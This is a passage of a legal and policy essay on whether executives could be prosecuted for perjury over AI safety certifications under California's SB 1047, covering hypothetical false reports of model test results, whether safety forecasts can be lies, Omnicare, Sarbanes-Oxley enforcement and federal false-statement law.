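In the first case, the officer relied on a flawed test. The testers asked badly worded questions, the model gave poor answers, and outside researchers later got useful help from it with better questions. The officer's statement was false and plainly material, but she believed it, so she is not guilty, even if a more careful executive would have noticed the problem. To convict her, a prosecutor would need evidence that she had stopped believing the result before she signed, such as a reply to a tester who had warned her that the questions were broken. The warning alone would not prove it, since she might have read it and honestly disagreed.

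The second officer saw that the model had failed a test, had the result removed from the draft and certified that the model had passed. This is ordinary perjury and the case most likely to end in a conviction. The prosecutor would want the original test report, a record showing that the officer had opened it, and both versions of the draft. A colleague who took part in the deletion could also testify, with the test report as the corroboration that section 118(b) requires. If the officer later tried to correct the filing, jurors could treat that as a sign that he had not meant to lie, but the deleted result would make this hard to believe.

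The third officer signed without reading anything, and her guilt depends on which sentence the prosecutor charges. The July certification had to describe what the signing officer had reviewed. If she listed test reports that she never opened, she knew the description was false, and the prosecutor could use the company's document system to prove it. Jurors could convict her on that sentence alone if they found it material. They probably would find it material, because the description helped the Division judge how far to trust the rest of the document.

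Her statement that the company had complied with the bill is harder to prosecute. If she trusted her staff and believed them, she is as safe as the first officer. If she knew she had no idea whether it was true, section 125 covers her. To tell these cases apart, a prosecutor would need something like a message reading "no idea what's in this, just send it". A prosecutor could charge both sentences in one count, but the jurors would all have to agree on at least one particular false statement, so a jury split six to six between the two sentences could not convict her.

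The fourth officer wrote that the model gives no meaningful help with a weapon, although the staff's test report had concluded that the team could not rule it out. Of the five cases, this is the closest to what worries the critics. If he had considered the report and honestly disagreed with it, he is not guilty. If he knew that the question was open and wrote an unqualified denial because it would cause less trouble, section 125 applies, and the best evidence would be a draft in which he replaced "inconclusive" with "no".

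The defendant might also have a defense if the model turned out to be harmless. The 1898 opinion said in passing that a witness who swears to something he knows nothing about is guilty even if it happens to be true. In the tax case a century later, the California Supreme Court stated that perjury requires proof of falsity. Neither passage decided a perjury charge over a true statement, but the later one matches the modern jury instruction, and a trial judge would probably follow it. A prosecutor would avoid the problem by basing the charge on a statement about the testing instead of the model. "Our tests found no meaningful help" is false if the tests were inconclusive, whatever the model can do.

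The fifth officer wrote only true sentences, but she reported that the model passed a test in May without mentioning that it had failed a more demanding one in March. Her sentence about May cannot be perjury by itself because it is true, and federal courts have reached the same result on literally true answers. The prosecutor would have to argue that the document as a whole was false. It certified compliance with a section that required the company to report the outcome of its assessment of whether the model could cause critical harm, and the March failure was arguably part of that outcome.

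Hedgecock's case supports this argument because prosecutors based their perjury counts on what he left off his forms as well as what he misstated. The California Supreme Court reversed those convictions over the jury instruction and did not question that an omission could be perjury. But the disclosure law in that case specified what officials had to report, down to dollar amounts, while SB 1047 did not specify whether the certification had to include a superseded test. The officer could claim that she thought only the latest result mattered. If the jury believed her, it could not find that she knowingly certified anything false. A conviction is possible, but I would not expect one without a message showing that she left out the March result to keep the Division from asking about it.

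### Who could have gone to jail

In each case, the person at risk would have been the one who signed. Under the July text, only senior executives could sign the annual certification, so a company could not have delegated it to a compliance manager. The certification due after a model's release had no designated signer, so whichever employee signed it would have been at risk.

Charging the company would have been difficult. The Penal Code's general definition of "person" includes corporations, so the wording does not rule out a charge. But a prosecutor would have had to attribute one individual's knowledge and intent to the whole company, and a court cannot send a company to jail. The bill's own civil penalties were the practical way to punish the company.

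Someone who did not sign the report could be charged under Section 127, which makes it a crime to procure another person's perjury and sets the same punishment. This could apply to a chief executive who persuaded the technology chief to sign a report that both knew to be false. The law deals less well with deception by subordinates. If a team leader faked the test results and the officer believed them, the officer would not have committed perjury, so the team leader could not have procured it. Having signed nothing, the team leader might escape the perjury chapter altogether, even though the certification was false because of a deliberate lie.

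An officer could try to exploit the same gap by arranging never to see bad news, since the rule that protects honest belief gives some cover to executives who ask few questions. The July bill narrowed this gap, because an officer who had read nothing would have had to admit it to the regulator or, like the third signer, make up a list.

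## Whether a safety forecast can be a lie

The most common objection to SB 1047's perjury clause was that it could send honest developers to jail for wrong predictions. Critics argued that the certification was about what a model might do, and that nobody can know this.

### How the critics put it

About 140 startups signed Y Combinator's letter, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. They wrote that developers "often cannot predict all possible applications of their models", so the people who misuse a model should be held responsible. They described the threat of jail for unforeseen misuse as a product liability standard, but perjury, unlike product liability, depends on what the signer told the state rather than on the harm a product does.

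Chris Lengerich (2024), founder of the startup Context Fund, had made the argument more carefully two days after Wiener introduced the bill. "Is it actually possible to perjure a future prediction?" he asked. He reasoned that a developer would have to combine uncertain predictions about a model with uncertain predictions about society, and that even well-informed forecasts can differ wildly from each other and from what happens. The task was narrower than he suggested, since the bill required developers to assess a short list of catastrophic capabilities rather than a model's whole effect on society, but they would still have had to judge those capabilities before the model existed.

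In June he told Bloomberg Law that perjury "makes a lot of sense if you're assessing retrospective statements". He objected to applying it to "forward-looking risk", which an unknown judge and jury might interpret differently ten years later. On this view, a bill could keep the perjury penalty if it made developers certify statements about the past instead.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, argued in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that the bill's standards were too vague for anyone to know whether they had met them. The certification had to describe the critical harms that a model "might reasonably cause or enable". Ng asked how a team could declare this under penalty of perjury when leading researchers weren't sure of the answer. He raised the same objection to the duty to protect a model in ways "appropriate in light of the risks", because experts also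 disagree about what is appropriate. He imagined a developer who releases a model with safeguards it believes are reasonable, and an aggressive prosecutor who persuades a jury years later that they were not.

Ng also suggested that a developer could rely on expert advice "to demonstrate that you had no intent to lie". That is sensible, but he thereby concedes that a prosecutor would have to prove intent to lie, and the developer in his example has none.

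### What Wiener's reply settled

In his July letter, Wiener called the startups' claim about jail "categorically false" and denied that incorrect predictions are perjury. He was right about the law, since California punishes only signers who know that a statement is false or that they are guessing. A developer who sincerely makes a bad prediction doesn't know it is bad, so the critics' conclusion is wrong even if both of their premises are true.

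The letter's other points were weaker. Wiener compared the certification to a driver's license application and a tax return, which people also sign under penalty of perjury. Those forms mostly ask for facts the signer already knows, such as an address or a salary. Tax returns also require some judgment, such as whether a business expense was necessary, but the signer of a federal return declares it true only to "the best of my knowledge and belief". The June text of SB 1047 contained no such phrase, although the Frontier Model Division could presumably have printed one on its form.

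Wiener defended honest predictions in general, but he also left out his best answer to Lengerich. By July, legislators had already removed the certification that developers would have made before training a model, so the bill no longer required the prediction Lengerich had attacked.

The startups had complained that the bill's terms were vague and would be "fodder for judges". Wiener replied in his letter that he had worked hard to make the language clear, and he invited the two firms to suggest better wording. He did not explain what "reasonable" or "appropriate" would mean in any particular case.

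An innocent defendant may also have to go through an investigation or a trial. Lengerich had warned that a judgment this uncertain would be slow and expensive to litigate, and Brookings noted a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the perjury clause. Supporters answered that enforcement would be light. Ari Kagan, an AI consultant working with Wiener, told a town hall in May that the Attorney General would have time only for "extraordinarily important cases". But the Attorney General's exclusive role covered only the bill's civil penalties. County district attorneys prosecute most crimes in California, and the bill would not have stopped them from bringing a perjury charge.

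Brookings observed that prosecutors rarely charge perjury, which makes a prosecution over an honest forecast unlikely, though not impossible after a disaster.

### Four things a signer can assert

A document about a model's safety can make at least four kinds of claim, and each can be false in a different way. Both sides wrote as if the certification made only one kind. Suppose again that a company is checking whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

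"On 3 May we asked the model 40 questions, and it answered six correctly" is a statement of past fact. The company's records can show that it is true or false, and an officer who has read them knows which it is.

"I believe that the model gives no meaningful help" is a statement of present belief. It is true if the officer holds that belief, even if the model turns out to be very helpful. An email to a colleague might reveal what the officer believed.

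"Our protocol gives reasonable assurance against catastrophe" is a judgment about whether a protocol meets a standard. Two careful experts could study the same test results and disagree, because the words do not specify how much testing is enough.

"The model will score below 20 percent when we finish training it" is a forecast. When the officer signs it, nobody can know whether it is true, though the answer may be clear a few months later.

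A person can lie in all four ways. If the company's own researchers have told the officer to expect a score of about 60 percent, and the officer agrees, then certifying an expected score below 20 percent is a lie about what the officer expects. It is a lie when signed, whatever the model later scores. The answer to Lengerich's question is therefore yes, but only if the signer does not believe the prediction. A failed prediction is evidence of a lie only if something else suggests that the signer expected it to fail.

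### When the law treats an opinion as false

The clearest legal account of this distinction is in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a U.S. Supreme Court securities case. Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing-home residents and accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. When it sold shares to the public, it said in its registration statement, a disclosure document required by federal law, that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks.

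Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 lets buyers recover damages if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or is misleading because it omits one. Buyers do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. The funds alleged that the company's opinion was objectively wrong, and a federal appeals court held that this was enough for their case to proceed, whether or not the company's officers believed the opinion.

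The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Justice Kagan wrote for the Court that "the coffee is hot" expresses certainty and "I think the coffee is hot" does not. She imagined a chief executive who claims that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a competitor released one with higher resolution a month earlier. The executive's claim is untrue, but if she had said that she *believed* her televisions had the highest resolution, the statement would have been true, because she did believe it.

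An opinion can still create liability under section 11 in the following ways:

- The speaker doesn't hold the opinion. The executive would be making a false statement about her own mind if she knew that her televisions were second best.
- The opinion contains a false fact. If she said that she believed her televisions were the best because they used a patented technology, and they did not use one, the word "believe" would not protect her.
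- The speaker leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion, and a reasonable investor would be misled. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements* discusses the Court's example of a company that states its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

The Court limited the rule on omissions. A company does not mislead investors merely by failing to mention a fact that weighs against its opinion, since investors do not expect every fact to support it.

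These rules fit a safety certification quite well. An officer who writes "I believe the model is safe" while thinking it is dangerous has made a false statement. So has one who writes "I believe the model is safe because it failed all 40 test questions" if the model answered six correctly. An officer who certifies a model as safe without having run any tests resembles the company that never asked a lawyer. Leaving one tester's disagreement out of a summary would probably not be misleading by itself, but leaving out objections from most of the testing team could be.

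*Omnicare* interprets a securities statute and does not govern perjury, but its reasoning about sincere opinions should carry over because it concerns what a person asserts by stating an opinion. The case for protecting an honest signer is stronger in a perjury trial, where the prosecutor must prove a knowing lie. Investors suing under the securities statute need not prove any intent to deceive, and even they cannot win just because an honest opinion was wrong.

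The rule on omissions would transfer badly to perjury. It depends on how a reasonable investor would understand a statement, while a perjury prosecutor must prove that the signer certified something untrue and knew it. Even within securities law, lawyers dispute how far the rule reaches. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* treats it as a poor fit for suits under section 10 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal law against securities fraud. An officer who swore to an honest opinion but hid its thin basis would therefore be hard to prosecute under a perjury clause, unless the clause also required the officer to describe that basis.

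### What SB 1047 asked developers to certify

The certifications included all of these claims, in a mix that changed as legislators amended the bill. The table sorts the main parts that carried the perjury penalty.

| What the developer had to certify | When it applied | Kind of assertion | Evidence that could show a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a planned model would score lower than a model plainly lacking hazardous capabilities | Before training, February to June | Forecast | An internal projection of a higher score |
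| That the developer could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability (from 5 June, give reasonable assurance against one) | Before training, February to June | Judgment and forecast | Messages showing that the developer thought otherwise |
| The methods and results of capability tests | After training, April to June | Past fact | Test records |
| The outcome of the assessment of critical harms | Every year, July text | Past fact | The assessment itself |
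| The critical harms that the model might reasonably cause | Every year, July text | Judgment and forecast | An earlier draft with a different answer |
| The risk that following the protocol would not prevent harm | Every year, July text | Present belief about the future | Messages expressing greater doubt |
| What the signing officer had reviewed, and what testing supported the certification | Every year, July text | Past fact | Document logs |
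| Compliance with the bill's safety section | Every year, April to July | Past fact and judgment | Records of skipped steps |

Until June, then, the critics were largely right that the clause concerned the future, at least for a developer that sought the exemption before training. But even then the developer had to certify "the basis" for its determination, and that basis was partly factual. It would include the older model's benchmark scores, the computing power planned for the new one, and any forecast by the company's researchers. The drafters did not make clear whether the developer was swearing only to these reasons or also to its conclusion, so a careful lawyer would have assumed both.

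The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it confusing that developers had to assess a model "before it exists". Its analysis quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which described a "catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models. The Chamber argued that a developer could not test a model without training it, and could not train it without first deciding that it was safe.

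The Chamber's conclusion did not follow from the bill, because a developer could train the model while meeting the safety duties and claim the exemption only after testing.

Opponents also exaggerated how much certainty the bill demanded. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said the exemption would make developers "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. Brookings found similar claims that developers would have to "prove" the safety of every possible use, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed that nobody could offer such proof, but pointed out that when the researchers wrote, the bill required only reasonable assurance. The earlier wording required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which sounded stricter and gave critics more excuse.

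The vagueness objection has more force against the certification of compliance. The California Legislature's text of 5 June required developers that did not claim the exemption to "implement all covered guidance", which included relevant industry best practices. A chief technology officer who certified compliance would therefore have declared, under penalty of perjury, that the company had implemented practices that no official list defined. The committee's amendments replaced this with a duty to consider guidance, which an officer can honestly confirm much more easily, but kept the requirements for "reasonable safeguards" and "other reasonable measures".

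Another part of the section required each developer's safety protocol to state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. If the protocol required 40 questions every month, the officer could find out whether the staff had asked them. A claim that the company had followed its protocol was therefore close to a statement of fact, though whether the protocol was good enough remained a judgment.

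Ng's worry about an unpredictable jury is more realistic for a civil case than for a perjury trial. In a civil suit over the company's safeguards under the July text, the court would have had to decide whether they were reasonable, and the company could have owed a large fine even if it had acted in good faith. In a perjury trial, vague wording would usually have helped the officer, who could claim to have understood "reasonable" differently. The prosecutor would have struggled to prove even that the statement was false.

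His example of the critical harms a model might cause may also have a practical answer. If the form left room, an officer could truthfully write that the company's experts disagreed and explain why.

### A certification limited to what the signer knows

Legislators could have met most of these objections by keeping the perjury penalty for the facts and requiring the judgments in the same document without that penalty. The July version's annual certification might then have read as follows.

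A safety declaration could separate facts from forecasts. In the first part, the company's chief technology officer would declare, under penalty of perjury under California law, that the declaration lists every test in the company's records from 1 January to 31 December of whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, including tests later repeated or replaced. The officer would also declare that it gives each result and the testers' own conclusion as recorded, and that the officer has not removed or changed any of them or asked anyone else to do so. The same part would list the documents the officer read before signing and the steps the safety protocol required that year, identifying each step that, according to the company's records, was not completed. The second part, outside the declaration, would give the officer's opinion that the protocol provides reasonable assurance that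 the company will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with the reasons for that opinion and the main reasons for doubt. It would also list the harms the officer expects the model could contribute to, with a degree of confidence. The officer would declare under penalty of perjury that they hold these opinions, but not that the opinions are correct.

The officer can check items 1 to 4 before signing and already knows item 5. Items 6 and 7 contain the judgment and the forecast. If the judgment or the forecast proves wrong, that does not make anything in Part A false.

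Item 5 keeps the rule from *Omnicare* that a person must actually hold a stated opinion. Without that rule, an officer who thought the model was dangerous could write that it was safe and commit no perjury. The rule still lets a prosecutor accuse an officer of insincerity after an accident, but the accusation would be difficult to prove without messages or other evidence that the officer believed otherwise.

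This draft would handle some of the earlier cases better than the original bill would. The officer who left out a failed test from March would have to list it, because item 1 includes tests that the company later replaced. The officer who changed "inconclusive" to "no" would have to reproduce the testers' conclusion under item 2, and could explain in Part B why he disagreed. The officer who trusted a badly designed test would still be innocent.

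The draft has weaknesses. It relies on the company's records, so a manager who wanted to hide a result could tell the staff not to write it down, and a subordinate who faked a result could still deceive an honest signer. A company that had run only two easy tests could list both truthfully and fully comply with Part A. The regulator would need staff who understood the subject well enough to notice that two tests were too few. The schedules might also contain details useful to someone building a weapon, so the state would have to keep them confidential.

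The same approach could have fixed the pre-training certification. A developer could have declared how much computing power it planned to use, what the older model had scored, and what its researchers predicted for the new one, with every written forecast attached. Even if the forecasts had all proved wrong, the officer could truthfully have sworn that the researchers had made them.

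## Whether criminal penalties deter liars or honest developers

Careful drafting can keep a perjury clause from punishing wrong predictions. Depending on how executives respond, the threat of prison could make safety reports more honest or mostly frighten people who were never going to lie.

### Why a fine may not be enough

Suppose a model will earn its developer $5 million a month. Testers find that it gives useful help with a biological weapon, and fixing it would delay the release by two months. Lying to the regulator would therefore be worth $10 million to the company. Under SB 1047's July text, the first fine for a $100 million model would have been at most about $10 million. If managers put the chance of getting caught at one in ten, the expected fine is at most about $1 million, less than the company gains by lying. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which lowers the expected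 fine to at most $100,000. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost, but only if somebody found out.

Prison changes this calculation because the company can't serve the sentence. The officer who signs also receives only a small part of the $10 million. Companies can still compensate officers for the risk. The legal scholar Romano (2005) cites research finding that firms cut chief executives' incentive pay and raised their fixed salaries after Congress made them personally responsible for financial reports, which she interprets as insurance against the added risk. An AI company could likewise pay its chief technology officer more for signing, though few people would accept a likely prison term for a raise.

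Supporters of requiring personal signatures also expect the requirement to make executives ask questions. That was part of the reasoning behind the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 of the act requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The requirement doesn't always work. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes an SEC complaint alleging that a chief executive signed both a filing and its certification without reading either.

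The best reason for a criminal penalty is that the regulator can't easily check what it receives. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) shows how much this matters, using a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authorities audited a random half of them, and the next year sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection from both halves. People hid almost none of the income that an employer or bank also reported, but they hid a substantial share of the income that only they reported. The letters led people to declare more of the self-reported income and had no effect on the rest.

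A company's private test results belong in the second category, so legislators have good reason to worry about false ones. But the Danish letters worked by making an audit seem more likely, without increasing the penalty.

### Certainty and severity

Most research on deterrence suggests that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, reached this conclusion and found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences prevents enough crime to justify the cost.

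California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two convictions for serious crimes with 25 years to life for another felony. Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, compared them with people who had stood trial for a second serious crime but were convicted of a lesser one. The first group's felony arrest rate was 17 to 20 percent lower, a real but modest effect for such a large increase in punishment.

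Certain punishment doesn't always deter crime. A Hawaii program gave probationers a short, immediate jail stay for every violation. In a randomized trial of 493 people, 21 percent of those in the program were arrested again within a year, compared with 47 percent of those on ordinary probation. A later trial of about 1,500 people in four other states found no significant difference.

None of these people were technology executives, who have more to lose and may be more sensitive to a small risk of prison. The sentencing studies also mostly measure the effect of adding years to an existing sentence, so they are a good reason not to raise California's four-year maximum for perjury but much weaker evidence on whether AI companies' false reports should carry criminal liability at all.

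The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended SB 1047 by arguing that perjury is rarely prosecuted. Like Wiener, he compared the certification to a tax return. He counted 300 to 400 federal perjury prosecutions a year among more than 80,000 criminal cases, or at most half a percent. For California in 2022, he found nine convictions for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, and none in the district that includes San Francisco. The California figures also appear to be federal, but state prosecutors would have brought cases under SB 1047.

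By his numbers, both honest and dishonest officers have little reason to fear prosecution. He conceded this, calling the penalty "mostly meaningless" because prosecutors so rarely use it.

Still, the overall rate doesn't show how often liars get caught, because nobody counts undetected lies. Unlike an honest officer, a liar has to worry that a colleague has a copy of the original test report. A perjury clause probably deters best where several employees know the truth and the law protects those who come forward.

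### Twenty years of Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the closest American precedent for SB 1047's clause. It requires a second certification from the same executives and makes a false one a crime. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the executive does so willfully, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

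The best-known case is Richard Scrushy's. He founded the Alabama healthcare company HealthSouth. According to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, his case looked like an ideal test of Sarbanes-Oxley because prosecutors had plenty of evidence and several of the company's finance executives had pleaded guilty. In 2005 the jury acquitted him of all charges. The certification charge was one of about three dozen, and jurors had to work through a 37-page verdict form.

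Timothy Hoeffner, a lawyer quoted in the article, said that if the jurors had decided Scrushy knew about the fraud, they would have convicted him of false certification. The verdict is therefore weak evidence against the certification charge itself. It is better evidence of how hard it can be to prove what a chief executive knew, even when subordinates testify. A prosecutor under SB 1047 would have faced the same problem. In 2009 an Alabama judge in a civil suit, which has a lower standard of proof, held Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

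Prosecutors have rarely used section 906, including through the 2008 financial crisis. HealthSouth's former finance chief Weston Smith pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges that included false certification, so writers who claim that prosecutors never succeeded with the section are exaggerating. The journalist McKenna also exaggerated in *Boston Review* by writing that the Justice Department had pursued no case apart from Scrushy's.

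A law firm's article, *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley Teeth* (2012), reports an explanation from David Cardona, a former FBI official who had moved to the SEC. He said the government began to doubt that it could persuade jurors in complex financial cases after a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns hedge-fund managers in 2009. A dispute over whether an AI model's test results were inconclusive could be at least as technical.

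The SEC has also rarely enforced the civil side of the law. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, call enforcement against executives of S&P 500 companies "nearly nonexistent". Their summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), counts fewer than two dozen actions over certifications from 2020 to 2024, while the SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 alone. They found one case in more than two decades that rested only on a knowingly false certification, and none that rested only on a negligent one. The SEC almost always added the charge to a fraud case. The usual targets were small companies, whereas SB 1047 would have applied to some of the world's largest technology companies.

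A law can change behavior without many prosecutions, but there is little evidence that requiring executives to certify their companies' accounts did so. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied an SEC order of June 2002 that required executives of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts, and found no unusual movement in share prices when they did. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that banks' share prices rose when their executives certified, especially at banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to judge. AI developers are also hard for outsiders to judge, so a sworn report might be worth more from them than from a retailer. But both studies measured what investors believed, which may differ from what executives did.

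In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after 2002 but more often changed business decisions to improve reported profits, such as by cutting research spending. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed many rules at once, so this shift can't be attributed to its certification requirements alone. An AI company afraid of being punished for falsifying a result could similarly choose an easier test.

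Because knowledge is hard to prove, legislators could require only recklessness. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, a law review comment, argues for criminalizing reckless certification. That would make it easier to convict an executive who avoided bad news. In AI safety, it would also give honest developers much more reason to fear prosecution, because experts disagree about how much testing is enough, and after an accident almost any decision to stop testing can look reckless.

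### Signing an honesty pledge

For several years, experiments seemed to show that a signature could improve honesty without any prosecutions. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues, 2012) reported that people lied less if they signed an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, participants reported their own scores on math puzzles for cash, and 37 percent of those who signed at the top overstated their scores, compared with 79 percent of those who signed at the bottom. In a field study of more than 13,000 car insurance policies, customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10 percent more miles, which suggested they were being more honest, since higher mileage can raise premiums.

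In 2020 the same researchers and two others failed to reproduce the result in five similar experiments with 4,559 participants and a direct replication with 1,235. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the original paper's insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper.

The retraction removes one argument for putting an AI developer's declaration at the top of the form. It has little bearing on perjury penalties, because the experiments compared two positions for a pledge and did not test the threat of prison.

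### The cost of an investigation

Critics have a good argument even if every judge reads the law correctly, because an investigation alone can harm honest developers. Chamber of Progress quotes Dean Ball's warning that developers "might be investigated for perjury". His phishing example doesn't involve perjury, but an investigation needs much less evidence than a conviction. An honest officer's defense is usually that he believed what he signed, so investigators would want to read his messages and interview his colleagues. Over a year of this, a company could lose a financing round or a senior hire, and the officer would get no compensation when prosecutors dropped the case.

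An ambitious prosecutor could impose that burden deliberately, since a rarely enforced crime gives prosecutors a lot of discretion over whom to pursue. Mowshowitz's comparison with tax returns is less reassuring here, because millions of people sign tax returns and prosecutors have no particular interest in most of them. Only a handful of executives would have signed SB 1047 certifications, and several were already famous and politically controversial.

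Prosecutors sometimes stretch laws about false documents. The law firm Jones Day (2024) filed a Supreme Court brief for four criminal law scholars who objected to a federal appeals court's reading of another part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The court had applied the section to knowingly false information on government forms, but the scholars argued that it covered only obstruction of investigations and formal proceedings. The example also weakens the critics' argument, because it suggests that a determined prosecutor may not need a new perjury clause.

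Legislators could easily have reduced the risk by letting only the Attorney General bring perjury charges over AI certifications, as SB 1047 already did for its civil penalties. One elected politician would still have decided whether to prosecute, but county district attorneys could not have brought charges.

### Refusing to sign, or signing too much

In a letter to Wiener on 2 August 2024, a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, accepted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct. But he objected that officers would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood" (a16z, 2024). That overstates the danger, since an honest omission isn't perjury. He also wrote that software developers had never had to certify risks under penalty of perjury before releasing a product,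 but by then the perjury clause applied only to models already in use.

His prediction that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk is more convincing. Such lists would protect the signer but make the document less informative. He cited Impink and colleagues' 2021 study of financial disclosures, which found that beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The Frontier Model Division would have had far fewer documents to read than a stock analyst does, but a 300-page certification could still make one alarming test result easy to miss.

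Section 906 avoids this problem by fixing the wording that executives must use to certify their companies' reports. They cannot vary it, according to New England Biz Law Update (2005), which also records that Scrushy twice failed to have the charge dismissed as unconstitutionally vague. But the fixed wording works because accountants have detailed rules for what a fair financial report contains. AI safety has no comparable standard, as a16z pointed out. A fixed sentence declaring a model safe would also have been the riskiest kind to sign under section 125 of California's Penal Code.

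An officer might also refuse to sign. Section 906 doesn't appear to punish an executive who submits no certification, as Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) observed. Joe Biden, then a senator, took the opposite view in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763* (2003), which cites a Justice Department letter agreeing that prosecutors could use existing criminal law against executives who failed to file.

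Under SB 1047's July text, a company that failed to submit a certification would have committed a violation and could have been fined. A chief technology officer's refusal to vouch for the company's safety work could still have given the regulator a useful warning. Capable people avoiding the job altogether would have been a worse sign. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of research on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, found that surveyed corporate officers didn't consider the act a significant problem, although its net costs and benefits remained unknown. Most of those officers had auditors and settled accounting rules to rely on.

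### Startups and the threat to leave

Wiener said the perjury clause could not affect startups because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. a16z replied that several startups in its portfolio had raised more than that. But raising $100 million is different from spending it on computing power for one model, and a startup that spent that much would have been the kind of developer the bill was meant to cover.

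Ramaswamy was right that the dollar limit had a gap. The July text also covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 computing operations to fine-tune, or further train, a covered model, and it set no minimum cost for this. He counted at least three existing models above that number, but they had used the computing power in their original training, not in fine-tuning a covered model. Wiener had written in July that no publicly released model had reached the 10^26 operations needed for coverage in the first place. The August amendments closed the gap by adding a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

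Ramaswamy also predicted that cheaper computing would soon bring many startups under the bill. For models trained from scratch, it would have had the opposite effect, because falling costs would have moved models below the bill's $100 million minimum. Companies would have come under the bill only by spending more. His claim that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law was also too broad, at least for the perjury clause, because the model's developer had the duty to certify. A startup that adapted another company's model without heavy fine-tuning would ordinarily not have had to certify anything.

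Critics also warned that companies would move. Chamber of Progress called perjury "a surefire way to force developers to flee California". Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, said that no rational founder would risk jail and that developers would go to places with more sensible rules. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

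a16z objected that the bill's text contained no such condition, and argued that state law ordinarily stops at the state's borders, so developers could escape by leaving. A court might have agreed about some of the bill's duties. Perjury is a poor example, though, because California's statute covers declarations signed elsewhere. A chief technology officer who moved to Texas and kept filing certifications in Sacramento would have faced the same penalty for lying. To avoid it, the company would have had to show that the bill no longer applied to it, or give up the California market.

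The letter's evidence of companies leaving is weak. It mentions new Apple, HP and Tesla offices in other states and technology job losses in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023, but it doesn't connect any of these to a law like SB 1047. Its better example is that Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from the European Union and blamed its regulations. That suggests companies may delay a product in a strictly regulated market more readily than they move their offices.

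Six days after Wiener announced the August amendments, which removed the perjury clause, OpenAI wrote to him that the bill would still drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

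## Federal false-statement law and reports from AI companies

A company that left California to escape SB 1047 would still have dealt with the federal government. The main federal false-statement statute, § 1001, already made it a crime to lie to the government, even in voluntary reports. Congress has not yet passed a law requiring AI developers to report on the safety of their models, but they risk prison if they lie in much of what they tell federal officials.

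### What § 1001 prohibits

The section, as printed in the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who acts "knowingly and willfully" in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. It prohibits:

- falsifying, concealing or covering up a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device";
- making a materially false, fictitious or fraudulent statement;
- making or using a document while knowing that it contains such a statement.

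Suppose the company whose model gave useful help with a biological weapon is reporting to a federal agency. An officer who writes that the model gave no help has made a false statement, whether in a signed filing or an email. An officer who forwards a colleague's report knowing that the colleague invented the results has used a false document, even without having written it. If a regulation requires the company to submit every test result, an officer who hides the bad one has concealed a material fact.

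A false "no" to federal agents can be a felony. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), agents visited a union officer at home and asked whether he had taken cash or gifts from a company whose workers the union represented. He falsely answered "No." Several lower courts had made an exception for people who simply deny their guilt, but the Supreme Court rejected it because nothing in the false-statement statute supports it. The same rule applies to an engineer if FBI agents ask her whether a test model ever reached the open internet, although she may decline to answer.

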